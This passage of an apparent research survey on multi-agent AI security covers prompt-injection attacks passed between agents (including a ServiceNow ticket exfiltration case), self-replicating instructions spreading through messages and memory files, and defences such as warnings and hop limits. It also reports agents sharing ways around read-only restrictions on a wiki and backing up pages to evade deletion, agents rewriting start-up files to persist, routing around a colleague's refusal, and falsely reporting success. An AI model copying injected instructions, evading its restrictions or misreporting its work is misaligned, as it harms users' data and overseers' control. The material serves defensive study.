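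The attack succeeded much less often when the roles were reversed. Four of the six combinations of database size and attack version produced no leaks, and the worst combination leaked once in 84 runs. The agent that reads untrusted content may therefore matter more for security than the one in charge. This is awkward for developers who save money by using a cheap model for routine reading and an expensive one for decisions.

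Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. Neither setup could send email, so they changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table. This is close to the comparison that the tests on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT lacked.

The effect of adding an orchestrator depended on the model. GPT-4.1 leaked about four times as often with one, and GPT-4.1 mini about twice as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often. Sonnet 4 never leaked when the database agent worked alone, but with an orchestrator it leaked about once in 78 runs on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4's training may have made it especially wary of suspicious emails, which would explain why it resisted the original version of the attack better. They conclude that a model's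 safety as a single agent does not reliably predict its safety in a team, or vice versa.

### Demonstrations by Trail of Bits

In 2025 Trail of Bits released several small systems, built with Google's Agent Development Kit, that show different ways to cause the same kind of failure. The company gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

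The simplest attack of this kind closely follows the web attack by Triedman and colleagues. A user asks for a summary of a page, and the page's contents lead the web agent to hand a task to the code agent. The framework lets agents transfer work to each other directly, so the web agent doesn't have to deceive the orchestrator. A rule that only the orchestrator may approve new steps would have no effect if agents could bypass it.

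Several demonstrations start with something other than a hostile page, such as a tool or a web address. In one, the attacker supplies a tool whose name suggests it makes search results safe to read. The web agent uses it, and the tool adds malicious instructions to some of its results. In another, the instruction is part of a web address. The system's security check covers the contents of web pages, but the address reaches the agent by a different route, so the check never examines it. Trail of Bits concludes that developers should put security checks in the software that coordinates the agents, since a check attached to one agent or one source of text can miss text that arrives another way.

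Another demonstration involves a loop in which the code agent can create web pages, the web agent can read them, and the web agent can give the code agent more work. An attacker who gets the code agent to run one program can use that program to create a page that influences the web agent later.

The remaining demonstrations use the web agent's memory of the user's preferences. A malicious page adds a false preference, which affects what the agent does on pages it visits later. In one case, the agents send private medical records to the attacker, even though the code agent runs in a restricted environment. The system has all three elements of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. No single agent needs all three if the agents can pass information to each other.

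### A commercial example

In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the business software security company AppOmni, found a similar weakness in ServiceNow, a commercial product that many companies use to manage requests to their IT departments. Its Now Assist feature includes agents that can read and update those requests. If an agent can't complete a task, it can find other agents to help.

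Costello created an account that could submit support tickets but not read anyone else's. He submitted a ticket with a hidden purpose, then used an administrator's account to ask an agent to categorise it. This agent could read and summarise tickets but not change them. After reading the planted text, it recruited a second agent that could change records, and that second agent copied confidential information from a restricted ticket into Costello's own. The product's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

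Two features of the product made this possible. Agents that a company deployed in the same place joined the same team by default, where other agents could find them. Agents also normally acted with the permissions of the person who had started the conversation, not the person who had written the ticket. As in OMNI-LEAK, the access controls allowed the action because an authorised user had unknowingly triggered it.

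In other tests, Costello gave an ordinary user the administrator role and emailed out the contents of records. All these attacks required the powerful agents to act without human approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for such actions and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack. But if its account of ServiceNow's reply is right, the two companies agree about what the agents do and differ on who should prevent it. Treating the behaviour as intended leaves much of that work to each customer.

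### Do models trust other agents too much?

All these attacks would be easier if models obeyed other agents more readily than they obeyed people or documents, and one study seems to show that they do. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to get 17 models to install malware. Requests from other agents succeeded with 82.4% of the models, and direct prompts succeeded with 41.2%.

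Of the 17 models tested, seven (41.2%) ran the malware when prompted directly, nine (52.9%) ran it when the instruction was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and 14 (82.4%) ran it when another agent asked. These percentages are shares of models, not of requests.

The pattern also had exceptions. Eight models refused the direct prompt but complied when the other agent made the request, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. Each model has only a single yes-or-no result, so chance could have had a large effect.

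An expanded version of the study used 18 models and tried six malicious prompts by each route. This narrowed the gap considerably.

| Route | Original study: models that ran the malware | Expanded study: models that ran it at least once | Expanded study: share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 7 of 17 | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
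| Another agent | 14 of 17 | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

The difference in attack success between direct prompts and requests from another agent is now small enough to be due to chance. The difference between documents and requests from another agent is larger. Attacks of these last two kinds both began with a document, so the results suggest that adding a second agent made the attack more likely to work.

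However, this may have little to do with trust between AI systems. The researchers told the second agent that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so obeying requests was its job. It also received the request without the surrounding document, which may have contained clues that something was wrong.

The two-agent attack failed when Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the second agent's general access to the computer with a tool that only checked whether another machine was reachable. The second agent extracted the machine's address and dropped the rest, so the handoff filtered out the malicious command. Three models working as single agents still ran the command. The attack succeeded again in the two-agent version with a different tool that was limited but more flexible.

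Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, found the opposite order of risk. They tested a team of six agents for analysing financial documents, using three older models. On the most vulnerable model for each type of attack, malicious text from tools succeeded in 43% of attempts and malicious messages from other agents in 31%. But they wrote different attacks for each route, so the gap may reflect the quality of the attacks rather than how much the models trusted each source.

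Research on how models weigh answers from different sources doesn't show a general preference for AI sources. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that four models were more likely to adopt an answer attributed to human experts than one attributed to other models, even when the experts' answer was wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), by contrast, a model was more likely to side with a mistaken AI majority when a single human dissented than when no human took part. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models gave a view more weight when it came from the user than when it came from another AI, and the most weight when it was presented as their own, though these effects were much smaller in newer models. All three studies concern opinions and answers, and a model that defers to an expert on a factual question won't necessarily run a program at the expert's request.

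*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten models by putting the same malicious instruction in different places while keeping the available tools the same. The instruction succeeded less often in a tool's output than in the user's message, by 19 percentage points for models trained specifically for work as agents and 27 points for the others. For the agent-trained models, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description but only 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool results as data.

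They didn't test messages between agents, but their results suggest that the direction of a message may matter more than whether an AI sent it. In a typical hierarchy, a sub-agent receives its orchestrator's request as a user message, which models are most likely to obey. The orchestrator often receives the sub-agent's report as tool output, where models are less likely to follow commands. This difference would help explain why boundary laundering works. It offers less reassurance about false reports, because an orchestrator can ignore every command in a report and still act on a false account of what happened.

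## How malicious instructions spread and persist through messages and shared memory

Most of the attacks described so far do their damage once and end with the task. An attacker can get further with an instruction that agents also copy, because each copy can affect an agent the attacker could never have reached directly. The cycle has four steps:

1. An agent reads the instruction in a message, a file or some other content.
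2. The agent acts on it, for example by sending out private data.
3. The agent writes a copy where another agent will read it.
4. The copy outlives the session, and the next agent to read it starts the cycle again.

Security researchers often call an instruction that spreads from agent to agent a worm, after the malware that copies itself between computers. Spreading and persisting don't always go together. A false preference in one agent's memory can last for months without reaching a second agent, while a message that every agent forwards but none saves is gone once the forwarding stops. Agents usually start a new session with only what their software loads, so an instruction persists only if it is in something the software loads or the agent chooses to open.

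### When copies multiply

Whether an outbreak grows depends on what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, *R*. Here it is the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect:

*R* = contacts × chance of copying

An infected agent's contacts are the clean agents it communicates with while infected. The chance of copying is the chance that a contact adopts the instruction and becomes able to pass it on.

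Suppose each infected agent has 5 contacts and the chance of copying is 0.3. Then *R* is 1.5, so each generation of infections is on average 1.5 times the size of the last, and a single infected agent leads to an average of about 58 new infections in the tenth generation. With 3 contacts, *R* is 0.9 and each generation is on average smaller than the one before. The expected size of the whole outbreak, counting the first agent, is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents.

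These are averages, and luck matters a lot at the start. If the contacts are independent, an outbreak with 5 contacts and a 0.3 chance of copying still has about a one in three chance of dying out, usually because the first few infected agents fail to pass the instruction on. The formula also assumes there are always more clean agents to infect. In a team of six, one infected agent can reach everyone directly, so the threshold matters much more for large networks.

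### The first agent worms

Researchers built several worms of this kind in 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988, spread between AI email assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari showed malicious prompts copying themselves from one agent to another within a team. Gu, Zheng and colleagues ran the largest simulation of the three in *Agent Smith*, with up to a million agents that could process images as well as text. A malicious image placed in one agent's memory reached nearly all the others in about 30 rounds of conversation.

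The agents in *Agent Smith* talk in random pairs. In each pair, one agent retrieves an image from its album and asks a question about it, and the other answers and saves the image in its own album. Infection therefore passes only from the questioner to the answerer. An infected agent can recover, for example when newer images push the malicious one out of a full album.

Let *p* be the share of agents that are infected, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. If there are *N* agents, there are *N*/2 pairs. A share *p*(1 − *p*) of those pairs have an infected questioner and a clean answerer, so each round produces about (*N*/2)β*p*(1 − *p*) new infections, while γ*pN* agents recover. Dividing by *N* gives the rate of change:

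d*p*/d*t* = β*p*(1 − *p*)/2 − γ*p*

When few agents are infected, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)*p*. The infection therefore dies out if β ≤ 2γ. If β > 2γ, the infected share grows and levels off at 1 − 2γ/β.

The threshold is the same as before, with recovery included. An infected agent stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds and asks the question in half of them. It therefore has 1/(2γ) contacts on average, and *R* = β/(2γ). If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, each infected agent has an average of five contacts and *R* is 1.5, as in the earlier example, and the infection levels off at a third of the agents. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.2 reduces *R* to 0.75, and the infection dies out.

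The equation assumes that all agents are equally easy to infect, which was reasonable for the simulation because every agent used the same model. It also assumes that any agent can meet any other, which is a poor description of a company's agent hierarchy, where a sub-agent may communicate only with its orchestrator.

### Direct messages

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that in most of this early work, the agents' memory systems stored incoming text and images exactly as they arrived, so no agent had to be persuaded to keep them. Their own study, written partly by researchers at Anthropic, examines spread through ordinary conversation. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on.

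In one of their two settings, six coding agents share a workspace and a list of programming tasks. The researchers infect one agent in advance and remove all its tools except private messages, so it can influence the project only by convincing its teammates. After each agent has had 30 turns, the software tells the clean agents it is about to erase their working text and gives them a last chance to write in their memory files. A separate model scores each memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counts as infected only if its file clearly advocates the planted idea.

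The researchers tested two fairly harmless causes (whale welfare and AI welfare) and two harmful ones (one country's dominance and AI supremacy over humans). The harmless causes spread among agents on nearly every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

In one run, a team of Haiku agents turned from their coding tasks to planning software for translating whale sounds. In the AI supremacy trials with Gemini 3 Flash, infected agents often changed start-up files so the idea would persist, and some discussed how to convert or shut out teammates that hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rarer. The agents in only one of 20 trials went as far as probing the cloud server they were running on.

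The infection spread much less when the infected agent could message only one teammate, which could then reach the rest, because it usually failed to pass from that teammate to the others. In the fully connected team, most of the spread came directly from the agent that the researchers had infected. Those results are therefore mainly evidence that one persistent agent can divert a small team, and weaker evidence of a self-sustaining outbreak.

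Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives clearer evidence of repeated copying. It describes attacks on a live internal platform of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and models in the GPT-5 family. They woke every few minutes, and by the time of the test they had built up reputations and weeks of conversations. They could post in a forum, exchange private messages, trade and send money.

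In one test, an attacker sent a single message to one agent, asking for private data about its owner and telling it to forward the same instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group disclosed data and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, at the owners' expense.

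Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so *R* could not exceed 1 and the attack spread along a chain rather than exponentially. An attacker could, however, have asked for more than one recipient. Six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 60% per hop. Still, the result shows that a single private message can set off repeated theft without further action by the attacker.

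Forwarding can also hide where an attack came from. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker asked one agent to find out about a second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of passing on the attacker's words. The second agent answered over five messages, disclosing its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Nothing in the questionnaire could be traced to the attacker, so a filter that searched for copies of the original message would have missed it.

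### Files and memory stores

The other setting in *Mind Viruses* tests whether an instruction can persist through saved files alone. An infected agent meets a clean one, and each gets ten turns. The software then erases the newly infected agent's working text and pairs that agent with another clean one. Each agent has its own computer, so only its saved files can carry the instruction from one meeting to the next.

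Each computer comes with a memory file, which starts empty, and a file describing the agent's character and aims. The software inserts the second file into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues borrowed this design from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents.

In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, four instructions that each demanded a specific action spread from agent to agent on both models. The actions ranged from creating a text file with a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's personal files. The rates of spread stayed roughly constant after a small early drop. An instruction to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

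How often infected agents infected clean ones depended heavily on where an agent saved the instruction, as the table shows. The last column is one divided by the success rate, which is the average number of contacts an agent would need to infect another.

| Where the instruction was | Share of later infections | Other agent infected | Infected agent failed to spread it | Other agent resisted | Contacts needed for *R* = 1 |
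|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% | 1.6 |
| File loaded into standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

Agents with the instruction in an ordinary file mostly failed to spread it because they never tried. They either didn't open the file or didn't treat its contents as something to act on. When they tried, they succeeded more than half the time. The software loaded the other file into the agent's standing instructions, which in effect gave the attacker's text more authority. This fits Syed and Yasaei's finding that models obey the same words more readily when they appear in a place reserved for instructions.

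On Microsoft's platform, an attacker used three accounts that vouched for one another to contact agents about an invented audit. In response, one agent added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Developers could make it much harder for malicious instructions to persist by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions, or by requiring a person to approve each change.

A memory store is a database from which software retrieves whatever looks relevant to the current task. An instruction stored there can reach many agents, even ones that have no contact with the agent that wrote it. But it has no effect until the software retrieves it, so its spread depends on how often it looks relevant to ordinary tasks. Shared folders and codebases are similar, except that agents usually choose what to open. Honest errors can also persist in all these places, and an agent that finds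 one may be unable to tell who wrote it or why.

OpenAI's *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* (September 2026) shows that quite recent models will copy prompt injections. GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes as an automated model for finding vulnerabilities, found the attacks. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, agents copied injections into emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. In one simulation an agent also deleted a folder of reports, and in another an agent removed a security scan from the build script.

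The email and file tests used internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools. In each published example, a single agent reproduces the injection, but no second agent reads the copy and repeats it, so the examples cover only the first three steps of the cycle. They show that an agent can copy an injection, but *R* also depends on whether the next agent obeys the copy, which the examples don't test.

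Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding because the attack was new, although Morris II had used the same basic idea to spread through email assistants two years earlier. The finding matters more because it shows that an automated attacker could still make current models spread malicious instructions, and because OpenAI discovered this during its own training. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training. OpenAI expects its future models to resist such injections better as a result.

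### Public boards

A post on a public board can reach every agent that uses the board. Each agent is usually much less likely to copy it, though, because the post competes with everything else on the page and agents have less reason to trust it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. The methods that had worked in private conversations failed there. Some posts infected an agent, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect other agents. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding ordinary malware. Once an agent ran it, the malware rewrote the agent's standing instructions, so no further persuasion was needed.

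A false claim may spread more easily on a message board than a set of instructions does. On Microsoft's platform, the attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and 108 of those comments came from the agent that had posted it. Other agents invented incidents to support the accusation. One agent objected to the thread, and its comment got more downvotes than upvotes.

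These agents repeated and added to a claim that seemed popular, and each new comment made it more visible. None of them had to copy an instruction. The simple formula for *R* fits this kind of spread badly because it treats every contact as equally persuasive. On a forum with voting, an agent can become more likely to believe a claim as more agents repeat it.

### What makes agents resist

How easily an agent is infected depends on its model, but more capable models aren't always safer. In the chain of meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the malicious instruction in its standing instructions, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its character file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, so a model's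 resistance in one test may not predict its resistance in another.

Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the instruction less, mostly because they focused on their work and didn't mention it. This protection is fragile because the instruction was still in their files. Telling agents that they were meeting strangers on a social network also reduced infection substantially.

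The strongest protection was a three-sentence warning about self-spreading ideas. It told agents to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on to the next agent. With this warning in their standing instructions, no clean agent became infected with any of the four action instructions, and some persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own files.

Nasr and colleagues found that a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail badly against attacks designed to beat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore tried more than 150 new versions of their instructions against Haiku agents that had the warning, and none spread beyond one hop. This result is encouraging. A plausible reason for it is that an instruction usually has to include a request to pass it on if it is to spread by persuasion, and the warning describes exactly that request.

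But the test covered only 150 attempts on one model, and the researchers can't rule out an attack that first convinces an agent to ignore its standing instructions. Others have shifted agents' preferences through conversations that seem harmless and contain no request to spread anything. The warning also doesn't stop an agent from passing on a false report it believes. It is easy to add and makes copying less likely for one kind of attack, but it doesn't provide a guarantee like CaMeL's.

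### Defences that spread too

On Microsoft's platform, a few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its only relevant instruction was a general one to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the statement's language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the same norms before facing any attack.

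Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much this slowed the attacks. It also had no matching platform without the cautious agents, so some of the improvement could have come from agents having seen the attacks before. The defence spread through visible posts and votes, as the smear campaign did, so an attacker who could manipulate the forum might promote false warnings just as easily.

*Cowpox* (2025), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a defence designed to spread between agents. It is named after the mild disease once used to protect people from smallpox. The defence is for systems like the one in *Agent Smith*, in which agents store and exchange images. A small number of agents check for signs of infection. When one finds a malicious item, it creates a "cure", another item that the memory system will retrieve instead of the malicious one. The cure then passes between agents in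 ordinary conversation, protecting clean agents and helping infected ones recover.

A simplified model shows why this can work. Let *c* be the share of agents that have the cure, and δ the chance that a questioner with the cure passes it to an answerer without it. By the same reasoning as before:

d*c*/d*t* = δ*c*(1 − *c*)/2

In this model, agents never lose the cure, so there is no recovery term. As long as at least one agent has the cure and δ is above zero, the share of agents with it, *c*, rises towards 1. Infected agents can't make up more than the remaining 1 − *c*, so their share falls towards zero, however contagious the attack is. A more contagious attack still infects more agents before the cure has spread widely, and the cure can't undo any data leaks that happen in the meantime.

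Wu and colleagues prove that their defence limits the expected number of infections. The proof assumes that a checking agent encounters and recognises the malicious item, that the memory system keeps ranking the cure above it, and that agents keep exchanging what they retrieve. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to evade the check or create an item that outranks the cure. The defence also needs a shared memory format in which one item can reliably displace another. Agents that persuade each other in ordinary language have no obvious equivalent, although the short warning in *Mind Viruses* sometimes had a similar effect.

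Simpler measures can also lower *R*. Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many hops a message can travel and how fast agents can send messages, and quarantining suspected outbreaks. Hop limits end a chain of forwarded messages even if every agent obeys the malicious instruction, but the software has to recognise a rewritten message as part of the same chain. Records of which agent sent what to whom would help with this, and with finding every copy afterwards.

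Cleaning infected agents one at a time may not be enough, because their neighbours can reinfect them. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that operators might have to reset most of the infected agents at once, unless they can make the cleaned ones immune. Keeping agents' memories separate would reduce the number of places to clean.

### Spread outside tests

*Mind Viruses* also contains the best search for a real outbreak. The researchers analysed 1.4 million messages posted on Moltbook up to 18 March 2026. They removed about half as spam for a cryptocurrency token, then used keywords and a model to find posts that tried to get other agents to spread something. This left about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. They then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or general meaning, which would suggest that other agents had passed the message on.

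The researchers found several attempts to spread instructions among agents but no clear success. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule produced most of the messages. A few other agents followed the request to repost, but there was no sign that their posts persuaded anyone else, and the activity stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, but it was also popular with people, some of whom may have told their agents to join in. The researchers call their analysis light, and a search for explicit requests would miss an instruction that spread more subtly.

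CBINEWS reports that OpenAI likewise has no indication that the self-replicating injections it found have appeared outside its training environments. Microsoft's platform was live but internal, and the attackers were Microsoft's own testers. There is therefore no public evidence so far of a malicious instruction spreading through several generations of agents without help from people or ordinary malware.

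Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, partly because attackers often have easier options. In a coding team that shares one computer, taking over a single agent gives access to the machine, and on a social network it's simpler to flood the site with posts directly than to get agents to do it. Harmful mind viruses also took considerable effort to make and often failed on other models. The researchers expect the danger to grow if companies use more specialised agents, since an instruction that spreads might be the only way to reach an agent several hops from the outside world.

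Agents have used a public site to pass information from one session to the next without any attacker involved. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made on a little-used German wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

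The agents were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers to their assigned questions and ways around their restrictions. One agent reported success with a workaround 14 minutes after another had posted it. When an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup under a name near the end of the alphabet.

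The agents seem to have reused the posts because they were helpful. Nobody had planted an instruction to spread them, so this was not a worm. But the posts outlasted the sessions that produced them and changed what later agents did. According to collusion.wiki, the agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May, and the first visit from an address linked to OpenAI came on 21 June. If four weeks of open activity by a leading company's own agents can go unnoticed, the lack of known worms is only modest evidence that there haven't been any.

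## How shared goals and shared models amplify mistakes

A team of agents can go badly wrong without an attacker. AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, gives agents from several companies a shared chat and file system. In mid-2025, four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, without pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent more than eight hours each searching over four days, while people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist.

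The agents shared a goal that required a mailing list, but none of them was assigned to check whether one existed. The other agents accepted one agent's error as fact, much as they would accept an attacker's false report.

### When a refusal is just another obstacle

An agent's refusal protects a team only if the other agents take it as a reason to stop. A refusal can look the same to an orchestrator as a broken link or a missing file, because in each case the subtask hasn't succeeded. *Kaer* (2026), which proposes a safer way for orchestrators to revise their plans, describes an orchestrator that assesses progress after every subtask and can replace the whole plan if the first subtask fails. The new plan may give the same job to an agent that doesn't refuse.

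Training may add to the problem. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of recent agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a check confirms that its result is correct. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at working around obstacles. Unless the reward also covers how the model got its result, the model is rewarded just as much for working around a colleague's objection as for working around a technical obstacle.

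Triedman and colleagues saw several teams of agents complete a harmful action after one agent had refused it or recognised the danger. In one run on Crew AI, the orchestrator reasoned that running a file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It made a dummy file to test this, noticed that the dummy wasn't what the user wanted, returned to the original file and ran the attacker's program.

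In a run on AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program itself, with a comment saying it was dangerous and nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several runs on CrewAI, the coding agent recognised the attacker's program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run the program.

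The researchers had planted an attack in each of these runs, so the failures weren't purely accidental. But the attack didn't have to overcome every agent's caution, because the team kept trying to finish the task after one agent objected. In the AutoGen run and the later Crew AI runs, an agent noted the danger in the code, but this didn't affect the decision to run the program. Triedman and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and the models they tested date from 2024.

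Splitting a task can also prevent a refusal, because an agent that sees only one step may not be able to tell what the step is for. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines this in CoAct-1, a system that operates a computer. Its orchestrator ran on GPT-5 and passed subtasks to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that worked through the graphical interface. The study used 80 harmful tasks and varied how much work the orchestrator handed over at a time.

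The orchestrator refused 5 of the 80 tasks when it used the smallest subtasks, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as a single subtask. Writing out the entire plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, made the harm easier to recognise. Each of the 80 tasks had already ended unsafely in at least one of three earlier runs, so the orchestrator would probably refuse a larger share of harmful tasks in general. Even so, the common practice of giving each agent a small, well-defined job seems to make it harder for the agent to notice harm, although it also limits what the agent can do.

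### What goes missing in handoffs

Suppose a staff member asks the office system to send Julie a summary of the applicants, leaving out anyone who has withdrawn. The orchestrator asks the database agent for the applicants, gets all of them, and passes a summary to the notification agent. The notification agent can't tell that some of the names shouldn't be there. Each sub-agent did what it was asked, but the orchestrator dropped the user's condition in the first handoff.

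An agent can also guess at missing information. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but the message doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the form had required those details, the booking agent would have had to ask.

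*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies real failures of multi-agent systems. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the system didn't achieve its task's goal. From records of these runs, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. To test how clear the categories were, three people independently labelled 15 of the records. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label more records.

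Reid and colleagues report that about a third of the failures arose between agents. In some, an agent withheld information that another needed, or guessed when it should have asked for clarification. In others, an agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning, or the conversation drifted from the task. This suggests that better models alone won't prevent every failure, because the information an agent needs may never reach it. But the share doesn't measure how much harm comes from using several agents, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks for other reasons.

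The agents in that study shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the study's results with failures among agents that each keep private information. Some problems disappeared when information was private, such as an agent losing the shared conversation history. Others got worse, including a task's scope becoming distorted when one agent delegated it to another. In both settings, agents sometimes ignored what other agents had given them.

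Later agents in a pipeline often fail to catch early mistakes. Barrak (2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, studied a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which a pipeline had to estimate a probability. The early stages produced little real evidence, the later ones didn't check it, and the pipeline gave a confident answer.

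Reid and colleagues call the underlying weakness a task verification gap, meaning that no agent compares the final result with the user's original request. Each agent can check its part against its instructions, but this can't reveal a mistake in the instructions. In the office example, only an agent that knew about the original condition could have noticed that the summary included people who had withdrawn.

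### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

How far a mistake spreads depends partly on which agents communicate. The researchers behind *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the standing instructions of the first agent in a system and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In pipelines, the error advanced one stage at a time. In a more connected system, an agent can meet the same error several times from different colleagues. If each exposure has an independent chance *q* of convincing it, the chance that it adopts the error after *k* exposures is

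1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If one exposure convinces the agent 20% of the time (*q* = 20%), five exposures convince it 67% of the time. If the agent knew that all five messages came from one source, the repeats would give it no reason to be more convinced. But agents often can't tell, because messages rarely show where a claim began. The researchers put their error in standing instructions, which models tend to obey, so the experiment is better evidence of how an established error spreads than of how often an ordinary slip becomes established.

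Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one bad agent harms the final result. They tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without telling the other agents, they made an agent faulty either by rewriting its role so that it introduced subtle errors or by altering its messages directly.

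Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents discuss the task as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods of introducing errors. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% for one method and 9.2% for the other.

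The robustness of hierarchical systems may come mainly from duplicated work, not from having an agent in charge. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask. One of their systems, for example, had two debaters and a judge. An orchestrator that gives every sub-agent a different job, as in the office system, has no other version to compare a faulty report with.

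A faulty agent near the top of a hierarchy can also do more damage. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 when errors were introduced through the product manager, which tells the other agents what to build, and 26.8 when they were introduced through the coder. Performance also fell more on programming (22.6%) than on translation (4.7%), where a small mistake is less likely to ruin the result.

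### What "17 times the errors" means

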